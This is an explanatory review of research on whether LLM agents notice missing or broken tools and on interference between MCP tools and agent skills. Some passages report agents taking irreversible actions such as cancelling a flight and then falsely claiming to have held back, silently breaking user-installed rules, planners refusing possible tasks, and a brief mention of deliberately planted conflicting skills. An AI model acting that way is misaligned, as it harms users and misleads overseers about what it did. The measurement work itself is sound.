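A model's output can contradict the tool list it was given. The most obvious case is a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models as prone to make up functions when a task exceeds their tools. This now seems rare in some models. Akash and Gupta found no made-up names in 2,599 calls by five versions of Anthropic's models. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the rate peaked at 1.87% of calls. A more common error is to accept a task that the available tools can't complete.

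Training is one likely cause. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that training rewards models for plausible answers and not for admitting uncertainty. Tests of finished models can't establish this, because they don't compare training methods.

A tool can also do less than its name suggests. Kirmayr and colleagues tested this with a simulated in-car assistant, sometimes leaving the route-finding tool in the list but removing the input for the destination. B is in a similar position because its alarm tool can't stop alarms. Vague tool descriptions may also make an agent's view of its own abilities less accurate, but this is closer to conjecture because the tests mostly remove things rather than reword them.

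Some obstacles appear only after the agent has started, for example when a tool fails halfway through. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that in 74% of the cases where agents wrongly continued past such an obstacle, a tool result had already revealed it. Rereading their list of tools wouldn't have helped those agents much, because they already had the information.

Tools that load only on demand create the opposite risk. An agent that doesn't see a tool at the start may refuse a task it could have done by searching for more tools. This is plausible, but the largest test of missing tools leaves such agents out, because removing a tool no longer makes a task impossible if the agent can find new ones along the way.

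### The first tests

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early tests, with 700 examples that people wrote and checked over several rounds. A model first had to judge whether its tools could solve a problem, then plan a solution and identify what was missing. In some examples a necessary tool was absent, and in others the tools had limited functions. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 37.0. The main source of error was judging whether the problem was solvable.

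Those models are now old, and the method had limits too. Experts had to write every example, and the models gave judgments about a fixed list of tools without attempting the task in a running environment. *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) changed existing tasks by swapping tools for similar ones or removing information from the request. A model could sometimes still complete a changed task, so people had to check which tasks had become impossible.

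A simpler method is to ask. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) puts the question "Do you have the right tools to complete the task?" and accepts yes, no or "I don't know". When the tools are missing, the model's score is

tool awareness = (number of "no" and "I don't know" answers) / (number of examples)

A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. Many later tests have the same weakness, because they include only impossible tasks or report results on the impossible ones separately.

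### Making tasks impossible automatically

FeasiGen, which Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, removes most of the manual work. It starts with tasks that have a fixed set of available tools. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and FeasiGen records the tools they used when they succeeded. Any tool used in every successful run counts as critical. FeasiGen then removes the critical tools and gives the task to the models under test.

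Here is a small example, which isn't from the paper. Mara asks an assistant to move her 6:30 alarm to 7:00. The assistant has five tools: list_alarms, next_alarm, set_alarm, dismiss_alarm and get_weather. Three agents succeed as follows:

| Agent | Calls, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | list_alarms, dismiss_alarm, set_alarm |
| 2 | next_alarm, set_alarm, dismiss_alarm |
| 3 | list_alarms, dismiss_alarm, set_alarm, list_alarms |

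Order and repetition don't matter, so each run becomes a set. The critical tools C are those in all three sets:

C = {list, dismiss, set} ∩ {next, set, dismiss} ∩ {list, dismiss, set} = {dismiss, set}

Removing C leaves list_alarms, next_alarm and get_weather. An agent can still find the alarm but can't change it, so it should stop and explain what is missing.

The method can go wrong if the assistant also has a tool called edit_alarm that none of the three agents used. The intersection would be the same, but the task would still be possible. To find out how often this happens, two people with experience building agents checked 283 of the finished tasks. They confirmed that 268, or 94.7%, were impossible. In eight of the 15 failures, another tool could do the same job. In two, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have supplied. The other five had no clear explanation.

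The process turned 2,327 original tasks into 1,036 impossible ones. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if all three models had completed it with the same critical tools. They kept 107 of the 165 tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop conversations, but report that GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of those 165, or about 32. The runs used to build the test must have differed from the later ones or used a looser standard for success. The human check is therefore a better reason to trust the labels than the agreement among the three models.

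### How often agents carry on

The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carries on instead of stopping:

FCR = P(agent treats the task as possible | the task is impossible)

The table shows results for nine models, averaged over four sources of tasks. The last two columns give the average number, in thousands, of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

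| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 3.8 | 10.3 |
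| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1.8 | 8.9 |

The models that completed the most tasks weren't the best at stopping. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally carried on less often than smaller ones, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model carried on more often than the next largest. Cheng and colleagues conclude that how a model family is trained matters more than model size. The τ-bench tasks, which need long chains of steps, were the hardest, and models carried on in 25.2% to 99.1% of cases.

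The test conditions behind these rates were favourable in one respect, because the instructions told every model to check whether the task was possible before starting. If a tool was missing, the model had to reply with "STOP" and name the tool. An agent on a phone may not be told to check.

The instructions also prohibited the model from using its own knowledge in place of a missing tool, so a model that correctly defined a word when its dictionary tool was missing was counted as wrongly continuing. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models had memorised answers from public tests.

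The paper's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It lists how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, such as 223 for GPT-5.5, but for all nine models that number equals the model's total false continues. Since the paper also reports on false continues that ended in failure, the list probably counts every false continue, whether or not the answer was right. Memorisation may still explain some of them, but it matters less for a request like Mara's, because a model can't stop an alarm by answering from memory.

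### The planner and the executor

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the capabilities it needs, and an executor then calls the tools. They report that this cut the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

Those figures don't fairly test the effect of separating planner from executor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a rate of 54.6% alone and 17.5% as executor with GPT-5.5 as planner. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so most of the improvement could come from letting a better model make the decision.

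Other pairs provide better evidence. Qwen3.5-122B carried on in 57.8% of cases when it worked alone, but in 4.1% when it planned for GPT-5.5 and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 54.6% alone to 7.3% when it planned for GPT-5.5. Making a model list what it needs before it acts seems to help it notice what is missing.

But it may also make the model stop too readily. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so nobody knows how often the pairs would have refused possible ones. The paper's combined score covers both kinds of task, but for the pairs it uses the success rate of the executor working alone, which assumes that adding a planner causes no false refusals. If about 5% of the "impossible" tasks are actually possible, an agent that judged every task correctly would carry on in about 5% of cases. The pairs' rate of 2.6% is lower,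 which suggests that the planner sometimes stopped when it didn't need to.

The single-agent results have a milder form of this problem. They include success rates on the original tasks, but those rates don't distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and failed.

### Testing both mistakes

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is possible, and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%.

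The test has 263 pairs and covers 17 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the possible versions correctly but 59.1% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, handling 91.7% of the possible versions correctly and 43.6% of the others.

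Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of obstacle, and models got about 67% of these pairs right on average. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) always stopped when a tool was missing if they had completed the possible version of the same task. There were fewer than 40 such pairs, and the environments had a median of 12 tools, but the result shows that current models can reliably notice a missing tool in a short list. When a tool was present but failed during the task, the average fell to about 56%.

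Three models appear in both this test and FeasiGen, with fairly similar results. Among pairs where it completed the possible version, GPT-5.5 failed to stop for a missing tool about 22% of the time, compared with 23.5% in FeasiGen. The figures were about 18% and 24% for GPT-OSS-120B, and about 43% and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

CAR-bench, the in-car test, is harder in other ways. The agent has 58 tools and 19 policies to follow, and talks to a simulated driver over several turns. In 90 of the 240 tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool, one of its inputs or one of its results, and the agent had to admit it couldn't help. They ran each task three times and counted only those the agent got right every time. A driver can't rely on an assistant that admits a limit once and invents an answer the next time. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others, but levelled off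 at 60%.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also found that open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when tools were missing. Models were far better at detecting explicit contradictions in the instructions than at detecting that a request left out necessary information. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models had more trouble with contradictions than with missing tools or information.

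### Is it cheaper just to try?

One could object that an agent doesn't need to know what it can do, because it can try and then tell the user if it fails. This avoids a check on every request and an annoying question on some.

In FeasiGen, models used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped, but the two counts come from different tasks. The tasks on which a model carried on may have been longer or more confusing, and would then have used more tokens anyway. The counts also leave out the tokens needed to check tasks that turn out to be possible.

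A rough calculation makes the objection look stronger. Suppose GPT-5.5 makes a separate check before every task, and the check costs 1,300 tokens, about what it used when it stopped early. Suppose also that the check is always right, and that carrying on with an impossible task costs 6,000 tokens. If p is the share of requests that are impossible, the check saves tokens when

(6,000 − 1,300) × p > 1,300 × (1 − p)

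which means p must be above about 22%. For GPT-OSS-120B, whose failures were cheaper, p would have to be above about 44%. Most people probably don't ask their phones for impossible things that often. A check that the agent makes within its normal work would cost less, but tokens alone are a weak reason to add a separate one.

Trying a tool is also a more reliable test of permission than checking the tool list, which may be out of date. If B tries to dismiss Mara's alarm and the clock app refuses, B learns that it doesn't have permission at that moment.

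The objection fails when an attempt changes something. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The attempt used few extra tokens, but it left the traveller without a flight. In 2.6% of runs where the agent should have stopped, it took an action that may be impossible to undo and then falsely claimed to have held back.

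An agent should try freely when it is only looking something up, and check first when it would change something. The models didn't draw this distinction. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Marples and Magill's telephone manager handled the same difficulty by holding every message until it had compared the outcomes. An agent's software could similarly let read-only calls through and hold the others for a check.

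### Knowing when a tool is needed

An agent that has all the tools it needs can also misjudge when to use them, calling one unnecessarily or answering from memory when it should have looked something up. In June, *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this on 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 needed tools throughout, 398 needed none, and 368 needed them only for some parts. A task of the last kind might ask for the capital of France and today's weather there, where only the weather needs a tool.

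Each model faced each task twice. The first time, it could only name the tools it would need. The second time, it worked normally, and Li and colleagues recorded the tools it used. They compared each set of tools, X, with the correct set, T:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

If a model uses both a search engine and a weather service for the question about France, it scores 1/2, because only one of the two was necessary. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for using none and 0 for using any.

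When tools were necessary, every model scored above 96% at naming them. GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% and then used the right ones 93.9% of the time. It did much worse on tasks that needed no tools. It correctly said that it needed none in 68.1% of these tasks, but refrained from using any in only 32.7%. In 45.5%, it said that it needed none and then called one anyway. The older GPT-5 correctly said that it needed none in 94.2% and refrained from using any in 58.5%, so newer models aren't always better at this.

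What these models said about needing tools poorly predicted what they then did. This matters if another assistant or a router relies on an agent's description of how it would handle a request. For a user, though, an unnecessary call is often harmless. GPT-5.5 still got 86.7% of these tasks right, and looking up a fact one already knows can be sensible. The labels are also open to question, because one model may need a tool for a task that another can do without one. GPT-5 produced the reference solutions, so the test may favour it.

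### Internal signals and actions

A month earlier, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had looked for this gap inside the models. Their paper, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defines the need for a tool separately for each model. They gave a model each question ten times without tools and counted it as needing a tool for any question it got wrong at least once. They then offered it a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it called one.

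One study tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Depending on the model, they called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary calls to the calculator and missed only 140 necessary ones. Llama-3.2-3B more often failed to call it when needed, missing 1,559 necessary calls and making 600 unnecessary ones.

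To see where this goes wrong, they examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each stage of processing a piece of text. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from such a list. If h is the hidden state, the probe for need is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are values that the researchers fit to examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A second probe, with its own values, predicts whether the model will call a tool.

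Both probes worked moderately well or better on arithmetic, though the need for a tool was harder to detect in factual questions. In the last layers, just before the model produces its first word, the two probes' w's were nearly perpendicular. They would point in similar directions if the model's calls simply followed its need, because the probes would then rely on similar patterns. Most errors occurred where the first probe had correctly detected whether a tool was needed but the model's action didn't match. Many of these cases weren't borderline, since the probe's output was often close to 0 or 1.

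Cheng, Fan and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", but "knowing" may be too strong. A probe shows that researchers can extract the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In arithmetic, a long multiplication looks harder than a short sum, and the probe might be detecting little more than that. Cheng, Fan and colleagues note that the need for a tool is easier to detect when the difficulty is visible in the question.

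The signal is still useful. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on the factual questions. Neither study of tool need removed a tool, so they don't show whether an agent that continues without a tool also has an internal signal that the tool is missing.

### Remedies within one model

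The probe needs access to the model's internals, so a phone maker that rents a model from another company generally couldn't use it. Asking the model to check whether a task is feasible doesn't require that access. But FeasiGen's instructions included this request, and GPT-5.5 still carried on with nearly a quarter of the impossible tasks. A separate planning step looks more effective, though someone would need to measure how often it refuses possible tasks.

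Training can give an agent the option to stop. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* adds actions that let a model put off using a tool, ask for clarification or choose another tool, and reports significantly fewer errors. Differences between commercial models also suggest that training matters. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by stopping more reliably, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. But the companies changed many things between versions, so the comparison doesn't show which changes helped.

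Written guidance can change an agent's behaviour without retraining. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at CAR-bench and use the comparison to write short guides, called skills. At each turn, the agent chose the guides that applied. With these guides, the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right in all three attempts rose from 59.9% to 94.5%.

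That figure covers tasks that Wu and colleagues had also used to write the guides. On a hidden set of tasks, the method reached 70% with GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model. This was 40% better than the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 50%. The method won the competition, but the agent still failed at least once on three in ten of the hidden tasks. The same guides helped GLM-5.2, a model from another company, improve from 62.8% to 84.8% on the tasks used in development.

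The last option is to leave less of the decision to the model. Akash and Gupta wrote a small program that checks each call against the register of tools. If the tool doesn't exist, the program sends back a structured error and the model tries again. This removed all 14 made-up calls from the Qwen3 models. The check is reliable and adds little overhead, but it can't help an agent that answers without calling a tool or calls an existing tool that is wrong for the job.

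Two other entries for CAR-bench put more of the rules into code. *Policy as Code* (2026) builds fixed policies into the functions the model calls, so the model doesn't have to remember them. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), the model proposes an action and a program makes the decisive checks. In the alarm example, a program on the phone could read the permissions and confirm that B can set alarms but not dismiss them.

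The program would still need to connect Mara's words with the dismiss function. A language model could do this, or the clock app's maker could supply a table that lists "stop", "cancel" and "turn off" as requests to dismiss an alarm. The program could then answer the question for any assistant whose permissions it could read, so it could also tell B that A can stop the alarm.

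## Tools and skills that interfere inside one agent, 2025 to 2026

Tests such as FeasiGen remove tools from a working set, but people who use agents mostly add tools from makers who have never tested them together. A new tool can make an agent worse at something it could already do, even if the tool works perfectly.

In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* named this problem. Tool-space interference occurs when tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make the whole system less effective when present together. The system may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. Telephone engineers would call this an unwanted feature interaction.

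Adding tools still usually helps. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that agents that operate a computer through its screen generally did better when they also had MCP tools. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents given exactly the right tools for simulated company tasks scored 13.8 points higher on average than agents with a web browser. Agents that had to find the tools in a large collection scored 8.4 points lower than those given the right ones.

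### Three routes to one GitHub task

Microsoft's example starts with Magentic-One, a team of agents that write code, run commands in a terminal, browse the web and read local files. An orchestrator agent assigns the work. If a developer adds another agent with tools from the MCP server of GitHub, a website that stores software projects, the team can do a GitHub task by visiting the site in the browser, running a command in the terminal or calling a tool on the MCP server. The orchestrator has to choose between these three options at every step.

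The choice matters because these routes don't share state. A software project can have several branches, which are separate lines of work on the same files, and changing the branch in the browser doesn't change it in the terminal. One agent could select the repair branch in the browser, and another could then edit the main branch in the terminal and report that the repair was in place. Permissions are also separate, so an agent with access through the MCP server may not be signed in on the website. Two assistants that keep separate alarm records on one speaker have the same problem.

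The route can affect performance even when the states agree. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same capabilities either as MCP tools or through a command line. On simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line. On simulated shopping tasks, it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with the command line. An orchestrator with a fixed rule, such as always preferring MCP, would therefore use the lower-scoring route on one of the two sets of tasks.

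### A survey of 1,470 tool servers

Microsoft then looked at how common the conditions for interference were. It sampled servers from Smithery, a registry with more than 7,000 entries, and hand-picked popular ones from Docker's MCP Hub. A program called MCP Interviewer started each server and listed its tools. GPT-4.1 planned at least one call to each tool, and the program made the calls and recorded the results. After Microsoft removed servers that were empty, failed to start or duplicated others, 1,470 servers remained, with 12,643 tools in total.

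Of these tools, 775 shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. The effect of a name collision depends on the client, the software that collects tools for the agent. Easterbrook and Payne report in *Tool-space Interference* that the model companies' services reject a request that contains two tools with the same name, so the user gets an error. A client that silently kept only one of the tools would avoid the error but misroute some calls, for example by sending a search meant for a company's own documents to the web. Names such as "websearch" and "web_search" don't collide, but a model can easily confuse them.

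These collisions are spread across a whole catalogue, which nobody installs in full. If a user picked ten of its servers at random, the chance of getting two with a tool called "search" would be about 2%. But people don't pick at random, and someone who does research may well install several search tools.

Only 226 servers declared that their list of tools might change, although any server can change its list. If a server withdraws its calendar tool and the client keeps using the old list, a router that relies on that list will keep sending calendar requests to the agent. The agent will probably accept them even though it can't handle them. If the server adds a tool instead, the agent may refuse a request it could now carry out.

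The test calls also produced 5,983 results without an error flag. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them, or 59%, contained errors. One academic search tool, for example, returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." Software that relies on the flag would treat this as a success, and the agent could falsely report that the search had worked. An agent that reads the text may notice the problem, but some messages contain little detail. When one web-search tool failed, it returned only "error: job".

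The 59% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the test plan and judged the results, and the program lacked the logins that many of the most popular servers required. The survey shows that the conditions for interference were common, but it doesn't measure how often interference happened, because Microsoft inspected each server separately.

An agent can also have too many tools or get too much output from one. Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, twice OpenAI's limit for a single request. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in at once.

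### What the protocol and its clients have changed

Microsoft asked the Model Context Protocol's developers for formal namespaces, which would keep each server's tool names separate. So far, the developers have given clients advice instead. Model Context Protocol (2025) added guidance on tool names in November. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) suggests putting a server identifier other than the server's name for itself in front of each tool's name, because two servers can choose the same name.

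Many clients had already started adding prefixes to tool names. Anthropic's Claude Code did so at the time of Microsoft's survey, and Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) introduced an option for prefixes in a framework for building agents. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's command-line coding agent began adding them in April.

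Prefixes can make tool names too long. A bug report at Drupal, a project for building websites, describes software that kept its tool names within a 64-character limit, but a client's prefix brought one to 69. Prefixes also don't help when two tools have different names but do the same job. A user who asks for a web search usually doesn't say which company's search tool to use.

The July 2026 release addresses some of the problems caused by changing tool lists. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's tool list can no longer differ between connections. Each list now includes a hint about how long it stays fresh, and clients can ask to be notified of changes. A client that follows the hint should replace an old list fairly soon, but an agent could still use the old list until then.

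The same release removed hidden sessions, in which a server stored information from a client's earlier calls. A server that needs to keep something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. This makes the server's state easier for the model to track. The identifier doesn't connect the branch in a browser with the branch in a terminal, because no single server controls both.

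Under the specification, clients should pass flagged errors to the model, but an error that a server returns as ordinary text still looks like a success.

Long tool lists remain a problem. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompts grew roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and that the coding agents Cursor and Cline allowed at most 40 tools at once. A cap keeps the list manageable, but an agent can't use the tools it leaves out. In August 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol began work on letting servers reveal their tools gradually. The working group was still exploring several approaches.

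### Crowding and conflict

A new tool can do harm by taking up space or by conflicting with something already there. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) explains that developers need to tell these problems apart because they can fix crowding by shortening an extension's text, but must change what the text says to fix a conflict. An extension here is anything a developer adds to a coding agent, such as a tool server or a set of instructions.

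Microsoft describes several kinds of conflict. One tool may be described as "manage authentication settings" and another as "configure identity and access", so the agent could choose either for a request to set up logins. An extension may specify version 3 of a software kit when the team's own instructions require version 2. Several extensions may respond to a request to deploy a program, and the agent may call all of them or the wrong one.

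To measure the combined effect, Microsoft uses net lift:

net lift = (outcome with all extensions) − (outcome with none)

Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which one extension improves results by 15% and another by 12%, but the two together improve them by only 10%. It also reports having seen an extension help on its own but do harm when combined with just one other, though it gives no figures.

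Suppose a developer adds extension C to an agent that already has A and B, and results get worse. The developer then tests C alone, with A, and with B. If C improves results alone but worsens them whenever A is present, A and C conflict. If C worsens results whenever the total number of extensions passes some threshold, the problem is crowding.

This test can mislead, because removing the suspect extension also removes its text. A fairer comparison replaces it with an unrelated extension of similar length. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with skills, the written guides that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. They tested 312 pairs of skills that do the same job. Three Claude models each attempted a task with skill A alone, with A and a similar skill B, and with A and an unrelated skill C.

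Adding B reduced the share of runs that used A by 19.9 percentage points, while adding C reduced it by 5.9. Crowding therefore accounts for less than a third of the effect. The agents' compliance with rules that were in A but not B also fell by 5.6 points. They still completed about as many tasks as before, so measuring only task completion would have shown no harm.

In one example, skill A told the agent to save a note about unfinished work without committing the work to the project's history. When a similar skill, B, was also installed, the agent used B instead and committed the work. It completed the task both times, but the second time it broke a rule that the user had installed A to enforce. Its final reply didn't mention which skill it had used. The reply named the skill in only 0.9% of the 113 runs in which B replaced A.

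This is misrouting inside a single agent, and users have almost no way to notice it. It is also common enough to matter. Yan and colleagues reconstructed the skills in thousands of public software projects and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills did the same job as another in the same project.

Crowding is much worse in large collections. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, added 1,000 irrelevant skills and found that the share of needed skills that agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. When asked to select skills from the same collection as a separate step, agents chose 73.9% of the needed ones. They could still identify the right skills but often failed to load them while working on the task. Hiding the descriptions of the irrelevant skills largely fixed this.

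### Two skills in view at once

In most of the runs where Yan and colleagues found losses, the agent never used A. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) removed that choice by putting both skills in the model's instructions. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as describing a change to a program. Each skill had six rules that code could check, only one of which contradicted the other skill. For each pair, they also wrote an example output that followed all the rules that could be followed together.

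With one skill loaded, seven models followed 93% to 99% of its rules. When a second, related skill was also loaded, they followed an average of 61% to 62% of each skill's rules. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference. In 45% to 78% of outputs with the two related skills, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and none of the rules unique to the other, even though those rules didn't conflict.

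The worked examples in the skills caused most of this. Each example followed only its own skill, and the models copied its format. When both files ended with an example that followed both skills, these takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs. Telling the model which skill had priority didn't bring back the other skill's rules. The models did best with a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5, following 96% to 99% of the compatible rules. The tested models were fairly old, so newer ones may combine two skills better without help.

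Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, automate this kind of merging. Suppose one spreadsheet skill recommends a particular code library for editing, and another tells the agent to use only Python's standard library for auditing. These instructions look contradictory, but they apply to different stages of the work. SkillFusion handles them as follows:

1. A language model breaks each skill into constraints of the form c = (τ, δ, σ). Here τ is the type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style), δ is the instruction, and σ is the situation in which it applies.
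2. A filter selects pairs of constraints from different skills if τ₁ = τ₂ and σ₁ ∩ σ₂ ≠ ∅, meaning that they have the same type and can apply in the same situation. It also brings back some pairs that fail this test, for example if their type is uncertain or their wording is very similar.
3. A model labels each selected pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible. If its confidence is below 0.65, a second check follows.
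4. For a hard conflict, a model writes a rule for when each instruction applies, or gives one priority if no such rule exists. For a soft conflict, it looks for wording that satisfies both instructions. For redundant instructions, it keeps the more specific one.
5. The program combines the results into one skill, which agents can use for many tasks.

Five spreadsheet skills produced 160 constraints and 9,488 possible pairs. Of the 1,800 pairs the filter selected, only three were hard conflicts, 190 were soft conflicts, and ten were redundant.

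People labelled 300 pairs to check the filter, and marked 60 as incompatible. SkillFusion detected 36 of the 60 when it used only the strict test of type and situation, and 50 when it brought back some of the pairs that test had excluded. It detected 55 when it checked every pair, but false alarms rose from nine to 24. In a separate test, skills merged without the filter kept fewer of their original constraints, presumably because false alarms led the program to "resolve" conflicts that didn't exist.

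SkillFusion's merged skills beat a simpler method by 4.8 percentage points on spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 on web tasks and 3.8 on programming tasks. In the simpler method, a model wrote a merged skill, criticised it and revised it. SkillFusion's advantage over loading the skills unmerged grew with the number of instructions. In a test with artificial skills, increasing the number of constraints from 20 to 140 lowered success from 70.6% to 27.9% without merging and from 82.5% to 70.8% with merging.

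These gains are useful, but the merged spreadsheet skill kept only 147 of its 160 original constraints. If one of the missing 13 were a safety rule, a higher average score would do little to make up for its loss. The method also compares constraints mainly in pairs and relies on a model to interpret them.

People can plant conflicts deliberately too, using skills that each pass a security check, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, demonstrated.

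### Where the telephone analogy breaks down

Yan and colleagues cite telephone research as an earlier study of components that work alone but fail together. The problems are similar, but telephone engineers had specifications for their features, and the same events produced the same behaviour each time. Tools and skills have descriptions in ordinary prose instead of specifications, and an agent's behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

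The lack of specifications is the easier problem. Yan and colleagues used a model to extract 26,198 checkable rules from 3,115 skills, and two people checked a sample. These rules can serve as properties, much like those engineers wrote for call waiting and call forwarding. Skills are also plain text, so a user who has installed two of them can compare them directly, which a telephone company couldn't do with a rival's secret feature.

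But the telephone test assumed that each feature satisfied its property when it ran alone. With only skill A installed, agents followed 57.3% of the main rules that Yan and colleagues checked. A call-forwarding feature that unreliable would have failed its own tests before anyone combined it with call waiting. If an agent often breaks a rule with only A installed, one failure with both A and B installed doesn't show that B caused it.

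Agents' use of A also varied between runs with exactly the same setup, matching in 88.9% of comparisons. If an engineer compared one run before adding B with one run after, the agent's use of A would differ about one time in nine even if B had no effect.

Checking for logical consistency is also less informative for agents than for telephone systems. Felty and Namjoshi's tool looked for requirements that no telephone system could satisfy together. A similar tool should find the contradictory rules in the skills that Razmara and colleagues wrote and correctly pass the rest, but the models dropped many of the rules that would pass. A skill can also affect an agent that never uses it. *The Regression Tax* (2026), a study of nearly 6,000 runs, found cases where the mere presence of a skill's description changed the agent's behaviour.

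Unlike a telephone exchange, a model may not follow a priority rule written in its instructions. Claude Code has a built-in rule that a user's personal skill overrides a project's skill of the same name and removes the project's skill from the list. In Yan and colleagues' tests, models still read files from the overridden skill in 29.2% of runs.

Rules that software enforces carry over much better. Yan and colleagues wrote a guard that blocked the agent's first attempt to read B and directed it to A. The agent switched in 96% of the 179 cases. It then followed the rules found only in A as well as it did in runs where it had opened A first. The guard acts like a telephone feature manager and has the same limitation, because someone has to decide beforehand that A should take priority over B.

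The idea of interaction itself still works if it refers to a rate instead of a single outcome. Let S mean that the agent succeeds at a task of the kind A is for. The effect of adding B is:

Δ(A, B) = P(S | A and B) − P(S | A alone)

A negative value means B does harm, and a positive value means it helps. This is Au and Atlee's test, but with success rates instead of fixed behaviour. One can separate conflict from crowding by replacing "A alone" with "A and C", where C is unrelated to A but about as long as B. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also uses paired runs, comparing an agent that has a skill with an agent that has no skill or a similar skill.

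The result depends on whether success means completing the task or following A's rules, so developers still have to decide what each skill should guarantee.

### The cost of testing every pair

Measuring a rate takes many more runs than checking a fixed behaviour. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with A and 80% of the time with A and B. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs needed in each condition is about:

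n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

This is about 200 runs per condition. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 38,000 runs, plus 4,000 in total to test the tools individually. Yan and colleagues spent about $5,550 on 6,368 runs. At that price, the 38,000 runs would cost about $33,000. They would also take more than 3,200 hours of agent time, though many could run at once.

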